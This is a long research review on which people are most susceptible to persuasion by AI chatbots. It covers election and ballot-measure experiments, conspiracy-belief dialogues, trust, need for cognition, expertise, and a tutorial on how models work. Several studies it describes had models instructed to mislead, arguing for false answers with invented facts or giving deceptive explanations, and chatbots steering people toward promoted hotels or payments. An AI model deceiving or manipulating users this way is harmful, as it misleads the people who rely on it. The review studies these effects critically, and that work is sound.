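In the week before the November 2024 election, Lin and colleagues recruited 501 people in Massachusetts and asked for their views on a ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs, on a scale from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). Strong opponents and strong supporters either talked with a model that argued against their view or went into a control group. Everyone else talked with a model that argued for one side or the other.

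| Starting position | People | What the researchers compared | Difference in support (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong opponents | 99 | Arguing for "yes" and control | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Strong supporters | 209 | Arguing for "no" and control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |
| Everyone else | 193 | Arguing for "yes" and arguing for "no" | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |

Both extreme groups moved toward the other side, so an extreme rating doesn't mean that someone can't be persuaded. The middle group's figure is the largest, but it adds together movement in two directions. If the two conversations were equally effective, each moved people in the middle group by about 11 points, which is more than one extreme group moved and less than the other. If they weren't, one moved people more than that and the other less. The experiment had no control group for moderates, so it can't show whether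 they are easier to persuade than people with strong views.

Strong opponents appear to have moved nearly three times as far as strong supporters. The gap of 9.3 points has a standard error of about 4.7, so it is borderline statistically significant. The gap was clearer on a second question, about legalizing psychedelics in general, where opponents moved 17 points and supporters 5. Differences in room to move can't explain this, because both groups could have moved nearly the full length of the scale.

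The control groups suggest a possible explanation. According to the fitted model, a strong opponent who first answered 0 would answer about 7 the second time without any persuasion, while a strong supporter who first answered 100 would answer about 99. Perhaps the opponents were just as extreme as the supporters but less certain. With so few opponents this is a guess, and the arguments for legalization may instead have been better or less familiar. The same figures show how much regression to the mean would inflate the estimated effect in a study without a control group. Opponents who started at 0 ended at about 22 after the conversation, and a researcher using a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 22 points to the AI instead of 15.

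An average final rating of 22 is still firm opposition. One referee made a similar point about the presidential experiment, asking whether people were making only trivial concessions, such as moving from 100 to 98. Lin and colleagues had also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, the case for Harris raised the share choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points compared with the case for Trump. In Canada, the case for each candidate raised that candidate's share by 8 to 10 points compared with the case for the other. Some people therefore changed sides or made up their minds, but the average ratings can't show how many of them started with strong views.

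### Views that matter to people

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether beliefs that are important to people are harder to change, because some believers treat them as part of who they are. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they endorsed with ChatGPT, which presented evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. It also fell among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, including, according to the preprint, those whose beliefs were very important to their identities.

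These results show that argument can weaken even firm or cherished beliefs, but establishing that such beliefs are as easy to shift as others would take a direct comparison between the subgroups. The outcome of that comparison would depend on whether change is measured in percentages or points. If everyone's belief fell by 20%, someone who started at 95 would drop 19 points and someone who started at 60 would drop 12, so the firmest believers would move furthest in points. A belief rating also mixes extremity with certainty, because someone who is completely sure of a conspiracy theory can't answer 60 on the same scale.

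*Science* later attached a warning to the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that problems with the public dataset made some published values hard to reproduce. The researchers reanalyzed their data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the new results match the old ones in direction, significance and approximate size, and that the journal was still evaluating them.

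*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the average effect again in a different dataset, and so did *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), which came from a separate European team. The subgroup results deserve more caution until the correction is complete, because adding or removing a few dozen participants affects a small group more than the full sample.

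In the election experiments in Canada and Poland, participants discussed the policy issue they had named as most important to them, and the average effects were still about 10 points. A referee suggested that people may have especially firm opinions on their top issue, so a randomly chosen topic might have produced larger effects. Nobody has tested this yet. The closest evidence is that people who were more involved in politics moved less in every election studied, as the researchers report in the review correspondence, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. That finding comes from exploratory causal forests, and the persuasive effect was still significant among highly involved people.

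The 2.9-point effect in the American presidential experiment was much smaller than the effects in Canada and Poland. The researchers suggest this is because Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so the model had less to tell them. This would fit the results on factual questions, where confidence helped people resist persuasion most when they had the right answer and probably some knowledge to back it up. But the three electorates also differ in how polarized they are, and half of the American participants discussed the candidates' personal qualities, a less persuasive topic than policy.

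## Are people who trust AI easier to persuade?

People who trust AI may be somewhat easier for a chatbot to persuade, but the best evidence for this is one exploratory analysis of an election experiment in Canada. There is stronger evidence that changing people's trust changes how often they follow a chatbot's advice. People follow an adviser less after seeing it proved wrong, but this doesn't show who was easiest to persuade to begin with.

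### Trust in Canada, age in Poland

In causal forests fitted by Lin and colleagues, trust in AI ranked first of 19 traits in Canada, and age ranked first in Poland. The estimated effect was larger for Canadians who trusted AI more and smaller for older Poles, with every other trait held at its median.

The Canadian analysis is well suited to testing whether trust moderates persuasion, because participants were randomly assigned and their trust was measured before the conversation. Comparing two opposite conversations also largely cancels out differences in how much room people had to move, so those differences are unlikely to be the only reason trusting people appeared more persuadable.

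The main weakness is the small sample. The forest used only the 766 people who talked with the standard version of the model, not those whose model was instructed to avoid facts and evidence. With a residual standard deviation of about 18 points, even a simple comparison between the more trusting half and the less trusting half would have a standard error of 2.6 points. It could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more, such as the gap between effects of 13.5 and 6.5 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,600 people. The forest's task was harder because it involved ranking 19 traits using only part of the sample.

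Trust may therefore have ranked first in Canada and age in Poland by chance. If the two traits matter about equally, or neither matters much, random variation in the samples will decide which ranks first. Age may also have stood in for trust in Poland, if younger Poles trust AI more and the trees mostly split people by age. Both forests also included everyday use of AI, which probably overlaps with both traits. Or trust may really matter more in Canada than in Poland.

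If age was a proxy for trust, a campaign could target trusting people in both countries, but if the ranking was due to chance, targeting them might not work even in Canada. The next step is a preregistered test, in a new and larger sample, of whether people who trust AI more are easier to persuade.

### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,080 conversations between 770 adults and four language models, as part of an Italian project called Talk2AI. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said a conversation had changed their opinion. Agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change.

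Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, describe how the team collected the data:

1. Each participant receives one topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) and one randomly assigned model. Both stay the same for all four weeks.
2. Before each weekly conversation, the participant fills in questionnaires about personality, enjoyment of effortful thinking and trust in language models.
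3. The participant writes at least 50 words about the topic, and the conversation runs for ten turns. A hidden instruction tells the model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments. Prompts on the screen encourage the participant to challenge the model in return.
4. Afterwards the participant moves sliders to answer several questions, including "How much has this conversation changed your opinion" on the topic.

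Every participant talked to an AI, and only the choice of model was randomized, so there was no control group to show what people would have said without the conversation. Participants also didn't rate their opinions before each conversation, so the researchers had to rely on people's own reports of how much they had changed. The models weren't assigned a side to argue for, and the reports don't show which way opinions moved, since someone who became surer of their view could report as much change as someone who abandoned it.

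Without a comparison group, a trait that predicts high answers on a slider doesn't necessarily predict a large effect. Suppose Paolo trusts AI and Giulia doesn't, and each could answer the slider question after either of two conversations.

| | After a model challenges their view | After a model only asks them questions | Effect of the challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paolo (high trust) | 70 | 60 | 10 |
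| Giulia (low trust) | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Paolo gives higher answers in both cases, perhaps because he is polite, likes talking to chatbots or tends to push sliders to the right. But the challenge affects Giulia three times as much. Talk2AI has only the first column of numbers, which makes Paolo look more susceptible.

Some people consistently reported more opinion change on the slider than others. In a model of these answers, participants' traits and features of the conversation explained 17% of the variation. Giving each participant their own constant, which captures whether they usually answered higher or lower than their traits predicted, raised the figure to 55%. Some of this difference may reflect real susceptibility. But a person who answers 70 every week is reporting four substantial changes of opinion on the same topic in a month, which seems at least partly a habit in how they use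 the slider.

Trust also had the largest positive association with how human the model seemed, a question that didn't ask about opinions. This would happen if trusting people simply judged conversations with AI more generously, but it is also compatible with real persuasion, because a model that seems human may be more convincing. Asking how convinced people still were of their initial arguments comes closer to measuring belief, and age and openness were the traits that stood out on that question.

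The trust questionnaire covers more than trust. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people", but also with statements about spending a lot of time improving their prompts and feeling uncomfortable if someone cut off their access. The researchers dropped one of the eight statements, about trusting a model's results in general but keeping the final word for oneself, because it fitted poorly with the rest. That attitude may be the one that matters most for persuasion. An enthusiastic user could score high on the remaining seven statements as easily as a deferential one.

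None of this supports the title's claim that models persuade "only" susceptible people. To show that, the researchers would have to compare everyone else with similar people who had no such conversation, and find an effect close to zero. A large share of the answers about opinion change fell between 60 and 90 out of 100, which doesn't suggest that only a small minority was influenced. However, most people who started out highly convinced of their arguments remained so. Carrillo and colleagues advise reading the opinion-change answers as a "subjective sense of having been influenced" and not as a direct measure of lasting change in belief. On that reading, the study shows that people who trust language models are more likely to feel influenced by them, but not whether they are easier to influence.

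### Genetically modified food in China

In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3. Their attitudes toward the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a 7-point scale. Attitudes rose less among people with more experience of using AI and among people who trusted scientists more, which seems to suggest that people who trust AI are harder to persuade. But among the 556 people who were initially skeptical of the food, those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly further (p = .042).

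A person can easily trust scientists but not AI, or the reverse. Experience with AI is more relevant, but many people use a tool every day because they know when not to rely on it.

All three results also have a simpler explanation. For the period before the conversation, Xi and colleagues' model estimates the difference in attitude between two otherwise similar people who are one point apart on a trait. Adding the interaction coefficient to that estimate gives the difference after the conversation.

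| One point more of | Difference before | Difference after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in scientists | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Experience with AI | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Knowledge of AI (skeptics only) | −0.52 | −0.35 |

In each row, the people who started with a less favorable attitude gained more, which narrowed the gap. People who trusted scientists had perhaps already heard and accepted that approved products are safe, so the chatbot had less to tell them. Xi and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect as one reason people with more trust in science shifted less. If either explanation is right, these traits may predict people's starting attitudes but be a poor guide to how open they were to persuasion.

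The experiment can't establish whether people who trust AI are easier to persuade, because all participants talked with the chatbot. The control group's chatbot differed only in having no personal information about the participant. This design can test personalization, but the comparison between trusting and distrusting people relies on how much their answers differed before and after the conversation. Some of that change might have happened anyway when people answered the same questions again.

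### Changing how much people trust an adviser

People who trust AI may also be younger, use chatbots more or follow politics less, and any of these could be the real reason they are persuaded more. Researchers get around this by randomly varying what people learn about an adviser to change how much they trust it, then measuring whether persuasion changes too.

The factual-question experiments by Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's track record. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, when it always disagreed with them.

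| Experiment and adviser | Learned the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

An AI adviser's record strongly affected whether participants followed its advice when they could see that record, but had no detectable effect when they couldn't. Experiment 3 gives the most convincing evidence because the researchers randomly chose which participants would learn the correct answers. Those participants were about three times as likely to follow an adviser that had always been right as one that had always been wrong. The others followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often, but that difference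 could easily be due to chance (p = .35).

In the earlier conversations of Experiment 2, when an adviser disagreed with people who got no feedback, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Although they had rejected many false answers, they followed both advisers about equally in the fifth conversation. That conversation was about a question on which they were especially unsure, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on, but rejecting an adviser's earlier claims hadn't made them noticeably warier of its next one.

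The record also mattered for the one-line hints in Experiment 3. When participants received feedback, they followed the fifth hint 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% of the time if the earlier hints had been wrong. An adviser apparently doesn't need rapport to benefit from a good record. People may just learn whether its answers are worth copying. But human advisers gained little from a good record in Experiment 4, perhaps because they often gave poor explanations even for correct answers.

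People can follow an adviser they rate as unreliable. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% had just taken its final answer. (Under the researchers' assumption, about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of these answers.) People could therefore score as distrustful on a questionnaire about trust in AI, but still give way to a chatbot's fluent argument when they have no firm answer of their own.

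Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost more than gained. In Experiment 4, when GPT-5 disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% switched to its answer. After four conversations in which it had always been right, 90% did, not a significant rise. That comparison is slightly biased against finding a rise, because the adviser was usually right in the first conversation but only about half the time in the later one. In an exploratory comparison that addressed this, the rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041), so a good record may well add some trust.

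A high rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean high trust. In the first disagreements of Experiment 3, 61% to 74% of people who would learn the correct answers switched after a conversation, compared with about 30% after a bare hint. Both groups knew or could probably guess that the advice came from an AI, so if people had mainly been taking its word, the hints should have persuaded nearly as many of them. The arguments seem to account for at least half of the switching after conversations, though the instructions may also have put people off the hints by describing them as coming from an "experimental" assistant.

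These experiments show that trust in a particular adviser can cause people to follow it. They don't show that people who trust AI in general are the most susceptible, because the researchers didn't compare people by their initial trust. A bad record might lower everyone's reliance equally, or mainly that of people who began with the most trust. The second possibility would matter a lot for a model that misleads its most trusting users, because those users would also learn the most from seeing it corrected.

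Even then, they might misjudge the reason. In Experiment 1, the adviser had been instructed to mislead participants, but those who had seen it proved wrong every time rated that explanation (5.9 out of 7) about as likely as honest errors (5.7).

### Arguing back

People may also be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI, for reasons that have little to do with trust. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino published with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model instructed to argue against their initial view. The only difference between the groups was whether the researchers told them their partner was a chatbot or a person.

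People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also expressed less open disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks the last difference is important because people who defend a view come up with new reasons to hold it.

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Part of the appeal of arguing is the chance of changing the other side's mind, so people may argue less with an AI because they see little chance of persuading it.

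Three variations on the experiment support this explanation:

- When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, participants argued more and the AI label lost some of its advantage.
- The same happened when the researchers gave participants the goal of persuading their partner.
- When participants read a one-way message and couldn't reply, the AI label no longer had an advantage.

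The third variation is the most informative about trust. If the label worked because people believe an AI more readily than a person, it should also have worked when they could only read the message, but it didn't. The advantage apparently depended on people having a chance to argue and not taking it.

Other research does suggest that beliefs about AI's qualities play a part. Stanford (2025) reports that Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to messages opposing their views when told the messages came from AI. Participants saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The two sets of findings can both be right, because people might be more receptive to an AI's message and still be no more convinced by it than by a person's.

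Both sets of experiments compare the effects of labels rather than differences between people, so neither shows who is especially susceptible. Tomaino's explanation suggests a different trait to measure: whether someone thinks a chatbot can change its mind. Regular users may have noticed that chatbots often give in when challenged. If so, we would expect them to argue more and change their own views less. That would fit the Chinese study, in which experienced users shifted less, but it is only a guess.

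One result from Jones and colleagues gives a rough check on the label's effect. In Experiment 4, nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, and 53% of those with a human adviser wrongly thought it was an AI. People switched about as often whether they took their human adviser for an AI or a person (51% in one group and 47% in the other). But with only 123 people, the margin of error on that gap is about 18 points either way, so the label could still have a sizable effect. Participants also guessed after the conversations, so their adviser's arguments could have influenced their guesses.

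## Do education, expertise and reflective thinking protect people?

People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead in experiments with factual and reasoning questions. In Italy, however, they said that conversations with AI had changed their opinions more than others did. There is little evidence that education or subject knowledge protects people, partly because few studies are designed to test it. A short lesson on how language models work made people less likely to do what a chatbot was steering them to do, but it is unclear why.

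### Understanding and accepting

The psychologist William McGuire argued in the 1960s that a message changes someone's mind only if they take it in and then accept it. The political scientist John Zaller applied a similar idea to public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Knowledge helps people follow an argument about interest rates, for example, but it also gives them reasons to reject it. The chance of persuading someone is then

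chance of understanding × chance of accepting once understood

With some invented numbers, the people in the middle are the easiest to persuade:

| Knowledge | Understand | Accept if they understand | Persuaded | Persuaded if 90% understand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% | 72% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| High | 80% | 20% | 16% | 18% |

The figure was 16% among both the most and the least knowledgeable people, so a researcher who compared only those two groups might wrongly conclude that knowledge doesn't matter.

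The last column shows what would happen if a chatbot explained everything in plain words and answered questions until 90% of each group understood. The peak in the middle disappears, and the least knowledgeable people become by far the easiest to persuade. If real chatbots work like this, knowledge might protect people better against them than against a newspaper article. Testing this guess would mean measuring what people understood separately from whether they agreed.

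Understanding may also matter more for opinions than for actions. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. The kinds of conversation that taught people more also changed their attitudes more, but didn't produce more signatures. A trait such as political knowledge might therefore predict whose opinion changes without predicting who signs.

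### Strong and weak arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed another influential theory, the elaboration likelihood model. In this model, people who think carefully about a message are won over by strong arguments and put off by weak ones. People who think less about it rely more on cues such as how confident the speaker sounds, so the quality of the argument affects them less. Cacioppo and Petty also created the original questionnaire for measuring need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

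Suppose a strong argument moves people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, by 12 points and everyone else by 8, while a weak argument moves the first group by 2 points and everyone else by 6. In an experiment with only strong arguments, people who enjoy thinking would seem easier to persuade than others. With only weak arguments they would seem harder to persuade, and with equal numbers of each, both groups would move 7 points on average.

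An argument for a falsehood isn't necessarily weak in this sense. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models defending a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations. Careful thinking can expose a faulty step in an argument, but it helps less against an invented fact that the listener can't check.

### Opposite results for need for cognition

Jones and colleagues had students in their first three experiments complete the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire covering ten traits. For each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, students were 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch to the adviser's answer. The reported p-value (.005) implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 6.6 points. If an adviser persuades 70% of students with an average score, it would persuade about 66% of those one standard deviation above average and 74% of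 those one below.

Correcting for the ten traits raises the p-value to .054, just short of significance. But students with a higher need for cognition also shifted their confidence less, by 3.6 points per standard deviation, and that result remained significant after the correction (p = .009). The association is probably real but modest. However, students filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so those who had just given in to a string of bad arguments might have been readier to admit to disliking hard thinking.

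In the Talk2AI project, Carrillo and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition reported more opinion change. Their main text doesn't give the size of this association. At least three explanations could reconcile this finding with the result from Jones and colleagues.

One possible explanation is that the arguments differed. Jones and colleagues' advisers defended one definite answer, which was often false, so a careful thinker had a mistake to find. The Italian participants discussed open-ended issues, on which people who enjoy thinking may have found good points to accept. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's theory, but the models' arguments in the Italian study weren't obviously strong. An automatic classifier flagged logical fallacies in 14.5% of the models' messages, not much less than the 17% for participants' messages. A better test would be whether need for cognition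 protected Jones and colleagues' students more against false answers than against true ones. Their 3.9-point figure combines the two, but other researchers could separate them because the data are public.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Jones and colleagues recorded changed answers, while the Italian participants judged how much their own opinions had changed. A reflective person might report a big change because the conversation raised a complication they hadn't considered, even though they still held the same view. Someone who gave in without much thought might not notice the change.

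Another possible explanation is that the two questionnaires worded their statements in opposite directions. Jones and colleagues' students rated statements such as "I would rather do something that requires little thought", so a person who agrees with everything would score low on need for cognition. One of the two Italian scores covered the drive to take on complex tasks and devise new solutions, and the same person would score high on it if most of its statements were positive. People who agree with everything may also agree with advisers and move sliders to the right, which could produce both results even if enjoying thinking made no difference. Agreeable Italians did report more opinion change, which fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

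The experiments by Jones and colleagues deserve more weight on who changes their answer, because they measured what people did. But they apply only to students answering factual questions. They also had no group that answered twice without advice, so people who enjoy thinking may simply change their answers less often, whether or not they get advice.

When Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the overall score on the susceptibility questionnaire also predicted switching, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation. In the separate experiments the link was weak and inconsistent, and for switching it was clear only in the third and largest. The estimates were about the same size each time, so the smaller experiments probably had too few people to detect the link clearly. Scaling up the pooled standard error suggests that an experiment with 125 students could reliably detect only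 differences of about 9 points or more per standard deviation.

Even if the pooled estimate is right, the questionnaire would be a poor way to identify susceptible people, because a student scoring in roughly the top 2% would be only about 8 percentage points more likely to switch than an average student.

### Choosing whether to ask

People can also avoid bad advice by not asking for advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven cognitive reflection problems. Like the sourdough question described earlier, each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In their first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask ChatGPT whenever they liked. For each problem, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

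People working alone solved 46% of the problems. People with access to a chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so a wrong chatbot lowered their success by 14 percentage points. Those who asked it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time, but that figure overstates its influence, because many of them would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

Shaw and Nave also measured several traits, including fluid intelligence, for which they used a two-minute reasoning test. The table gives odds ratios for each standard deviation of three of them. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of 0.65 means 35% lower odds.)

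| One standard deviation more of | Asking the chatbot | Following it after asking | Solving the problem when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.93) | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.51) | 1.86 (1.26 to 2.75) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (0.48 to 1.02) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.44) | 1.96 (1.33 to 2.88) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (1.14 to 2.35) | 3.47 (1.79 to 6.73) | 0.36 (0.24 to 0.54) |

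People with a higher need for cognition asked the chatbot less often and solved more problems when it was wrong. It's unclear whether they were also less likely to follow its advice after asking, since the interval includes both much lower and somewhat higher odds. Much of their advantage may have come from not asking, or from already being better at such problems. Neither would help much against an AI that starts the conversation, or in a typical persuasion experiment, where everyone assigned to the chatbot has to talk to it. But the students in Jones and colleagues' study couldn't avoid their adviser either, and those with a higher need for cognition still switched less, so avoidance probably isn't the whole explanation.

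In the first study, people with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow wrong answers. In the second, with 485 people, fluid intelligence did not predict whether they followed the chatbot (p = .48). That analysis seems to have combined right and wrong advice, which could hide an ability to tell them apart. If half the advice is right, someone who follows 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones follows as much advice overall as someone who follows 75% of both.

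In the first study, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. This supports the idea that trusting people are easier to persuade, but Shaw and Nave measured trust after the problems, so people may have reported more trust because they had relied on the chatbot.

Two of their experiments come closer to changing how carefully people think. In the second study, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. The deadline should have made them accept more wrong answers if people normally took the time to check the chatbot, but they followed 72% of wrong answers with the deadline and 75% without it. In the third, some people earned money for correct answers and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, still less than half, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of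 its right ones. People can apparently catch more errors than they usually do, although these participants also learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes.

In an older experiment, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether cognitive reflection protects people from deceptive AI. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, they had 1,192 Americans rate news headlines or trivia statements as true or false. An AI then gave a verdict, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3, and participants could revise their ratings. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and the researchers concluded that cognitive reflection did not necessarily protect people. But explanations were less persuasive when they didn't logically support the AI's verdict, even if nobody checked the facts in them.

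This is weak evidence that reflection doesn't help. The researchers measured it with only three problems, and such a coarse measure could easily miss a modest benefit. They also appear to have mislabelled at least one statement. Black boxes are bright orange, but the researchers treat "The black box in a plane is black" as true and list the explanation that they are orange as deceptive. A well-informed person who accepted that explanation would count as having been deceived. One such error among 28 trivia statements would hardly matter, but several could make knowledgeable people look gullible.

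### Expertise

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability weren't harder to persuade on questions in those fields (p = .40 across all three). On the probability questions they were slightly easier to persuade (p = .036), but one such result in three tests could well be due to chance.

The measure probably captured very little expertise. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and most participants were undergraduates. Before any advice, each extra unit of rated expertise went with only about 2 percentage points more correct answers. A rating that barely predicts whether people know the answer is unlikely to predict whether they can defend it. People with higher ratings were also more confident, and as described earlier, confident people who started with the right answer were harder to mislead. Real knowledge of the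 question may therefore protect people, even though rating themselves as knowledgeable about physics doesn't.

Experts do respond to AI advice. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with physicians in China, AI advice reduced how often they prescribed traditional Chinese medicine. The effects were smaller among physicians who strongly emphasized the authority of doctors, but a physician could hold that attitude without being especially skilled.

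The reduction was larger among physicians who favored traditional medicine. This may be because they prescribed more of it to begin with and so had more room to cut back, though it might also mean that enthusiasts were easier to persuade. The experiment shows that medical training doesn't make people immune to AI advice. It didn't compare physicians with people outside medicine, so it doesn't show whether training makes people more resistant. Some physicians may have followed the advice because they could tell from their training that it was good.

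### Education and age

The average effect in the petition experiments held up after controlling for education, age, gender and income. Controlling for education adds the term for a trait (β₂G) to the regression described earlier but leaves out the interaction (β₃), so the result doesn't show whether education changes how much people are persuaded. The experiments had a control group, so their data could also be used to estimate the effect at different levels of education.

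*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for education with an interval, but for a slightly different question. In the study, 274 American adults interacted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third was a hotel booking assistant that promoted certain hotels. The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel. The table shows how the odds of persuasion changed with each one-point increase in several background measures.

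| One point more of | Odds ratio for being persuaded | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 1.02 | 0.83 to 1.25 |
| Expertise in AI | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1.20 |
| Experience with AI | 0.98 | 0.77 to 1.25 |
| Trust in AI | 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.39 |

None of these clearly predicts who gave in, but the intervals are wide enough to include moderate differences. Each extra level of education could change the odds of giving in by anything from a 17% decrease to a 25% increase. Everyone in the study encountered a persuasive chatbot, so even a precise estimate couldn't separate persuadability from other differences between people. For example, educated people might donate more because they have more money, which could offset greater resistance to the chatbot.

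The results for age differ between countries and outcomes. In the Polish election experiment, the estimated effect was smaller for older people. In Italy, Carrillo and colleagues found that older people remained more convinced of their initial arguments, even though they also found the models more human, which might make a chatbot more persuasive. But age wasn't a key predictor of how much opinion change people reported. The Italian study had no control group, and older people may have been more convinced from the start.

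### Teaching people how models work

Before the chatbot conversations, Fan and colleagues randomly assigned about half their participants to LLMimic, a tutorial of around 15 minutes. The others watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. In LLMimic, people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate sample answers, and pick which of two responses a reward model would score higher. They also see examples of manipulation, write persuasive messages about losing weight, and learn how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

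People who did the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who watched the video (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.96). If the chatbots persuaded half of the video group, they would persuade about 37% of the tutorial group, with an interval from 26% to 49%, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the tutorial worked by improving AI literacy or reducing trust in AI. The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from about 51 to 55 out of 70, but people with higher ratings were no less likely to give in (p = .72). Trust fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video, so it can't explain the difference between the groups. This kind of analysis is imprecise with only 274 people, and self-ratings may not measure the skill that matters. Perhaps people learned to notice when a chatbot was trying to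 persuade them. Those who had done the tutorial rated the hotel assistant as more persuasive, even though they chose its promoted hotels less often.

They may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who has just learned how AI manipulates people, and then meets a chatbot asking for money, may assume they are supposed to refuse. People who watched the history video had no comparable hint. Refusing also had no real consequences, because participants knew the payments were hypothetical.

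The tutorial reduced persuasion by both the charity chatbot and the one asking for money without a cause, so it may have made people warier in general without improving their judgment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial promised more to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 compared with $61). This could reflect better judgment, but the tutorial also changed who agreed to pay, so the two groups may not be comparable. A more convincing trial would use real money and give the control group a plain warning about manipulative chatbots, to test whether learning how models work helps more than the warning alone.

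## Are the differences between people large enough to exploit?

Groups such as liberals and conservatives mostly seem to respond to persuasion in similar ways, and tailoring a message to the listener usually adds little. This is good evidence against large, predictable differences in which arguments persuade which people. It is weaker evidence that everyone is equally easy to persuade, because a very persuadable person may accept any decent argument, tailored or not.

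### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock makes the best-known case that people respond alike to persuasion. Coppock argues that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, both sides move toward it by about the same amount. A graph of their average opinions before and after would show two roughly parallel lines, with supporters of a policy still liking it more than opponents do. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) write in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that research in this tradition finds small but lasting effects, provided that the message doesn't strongly signal which political group it comes from.

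Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, found that advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign had small effects across nearly all the people and circumstances they studied. They repeated the same experiment week after week, 59 experiments in all, with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly, and attack advertisements did no better than positive ones. These results count against a common explanation for small average effects, that advertisements work well on some people in some circumstances and hardly at all otherwise.

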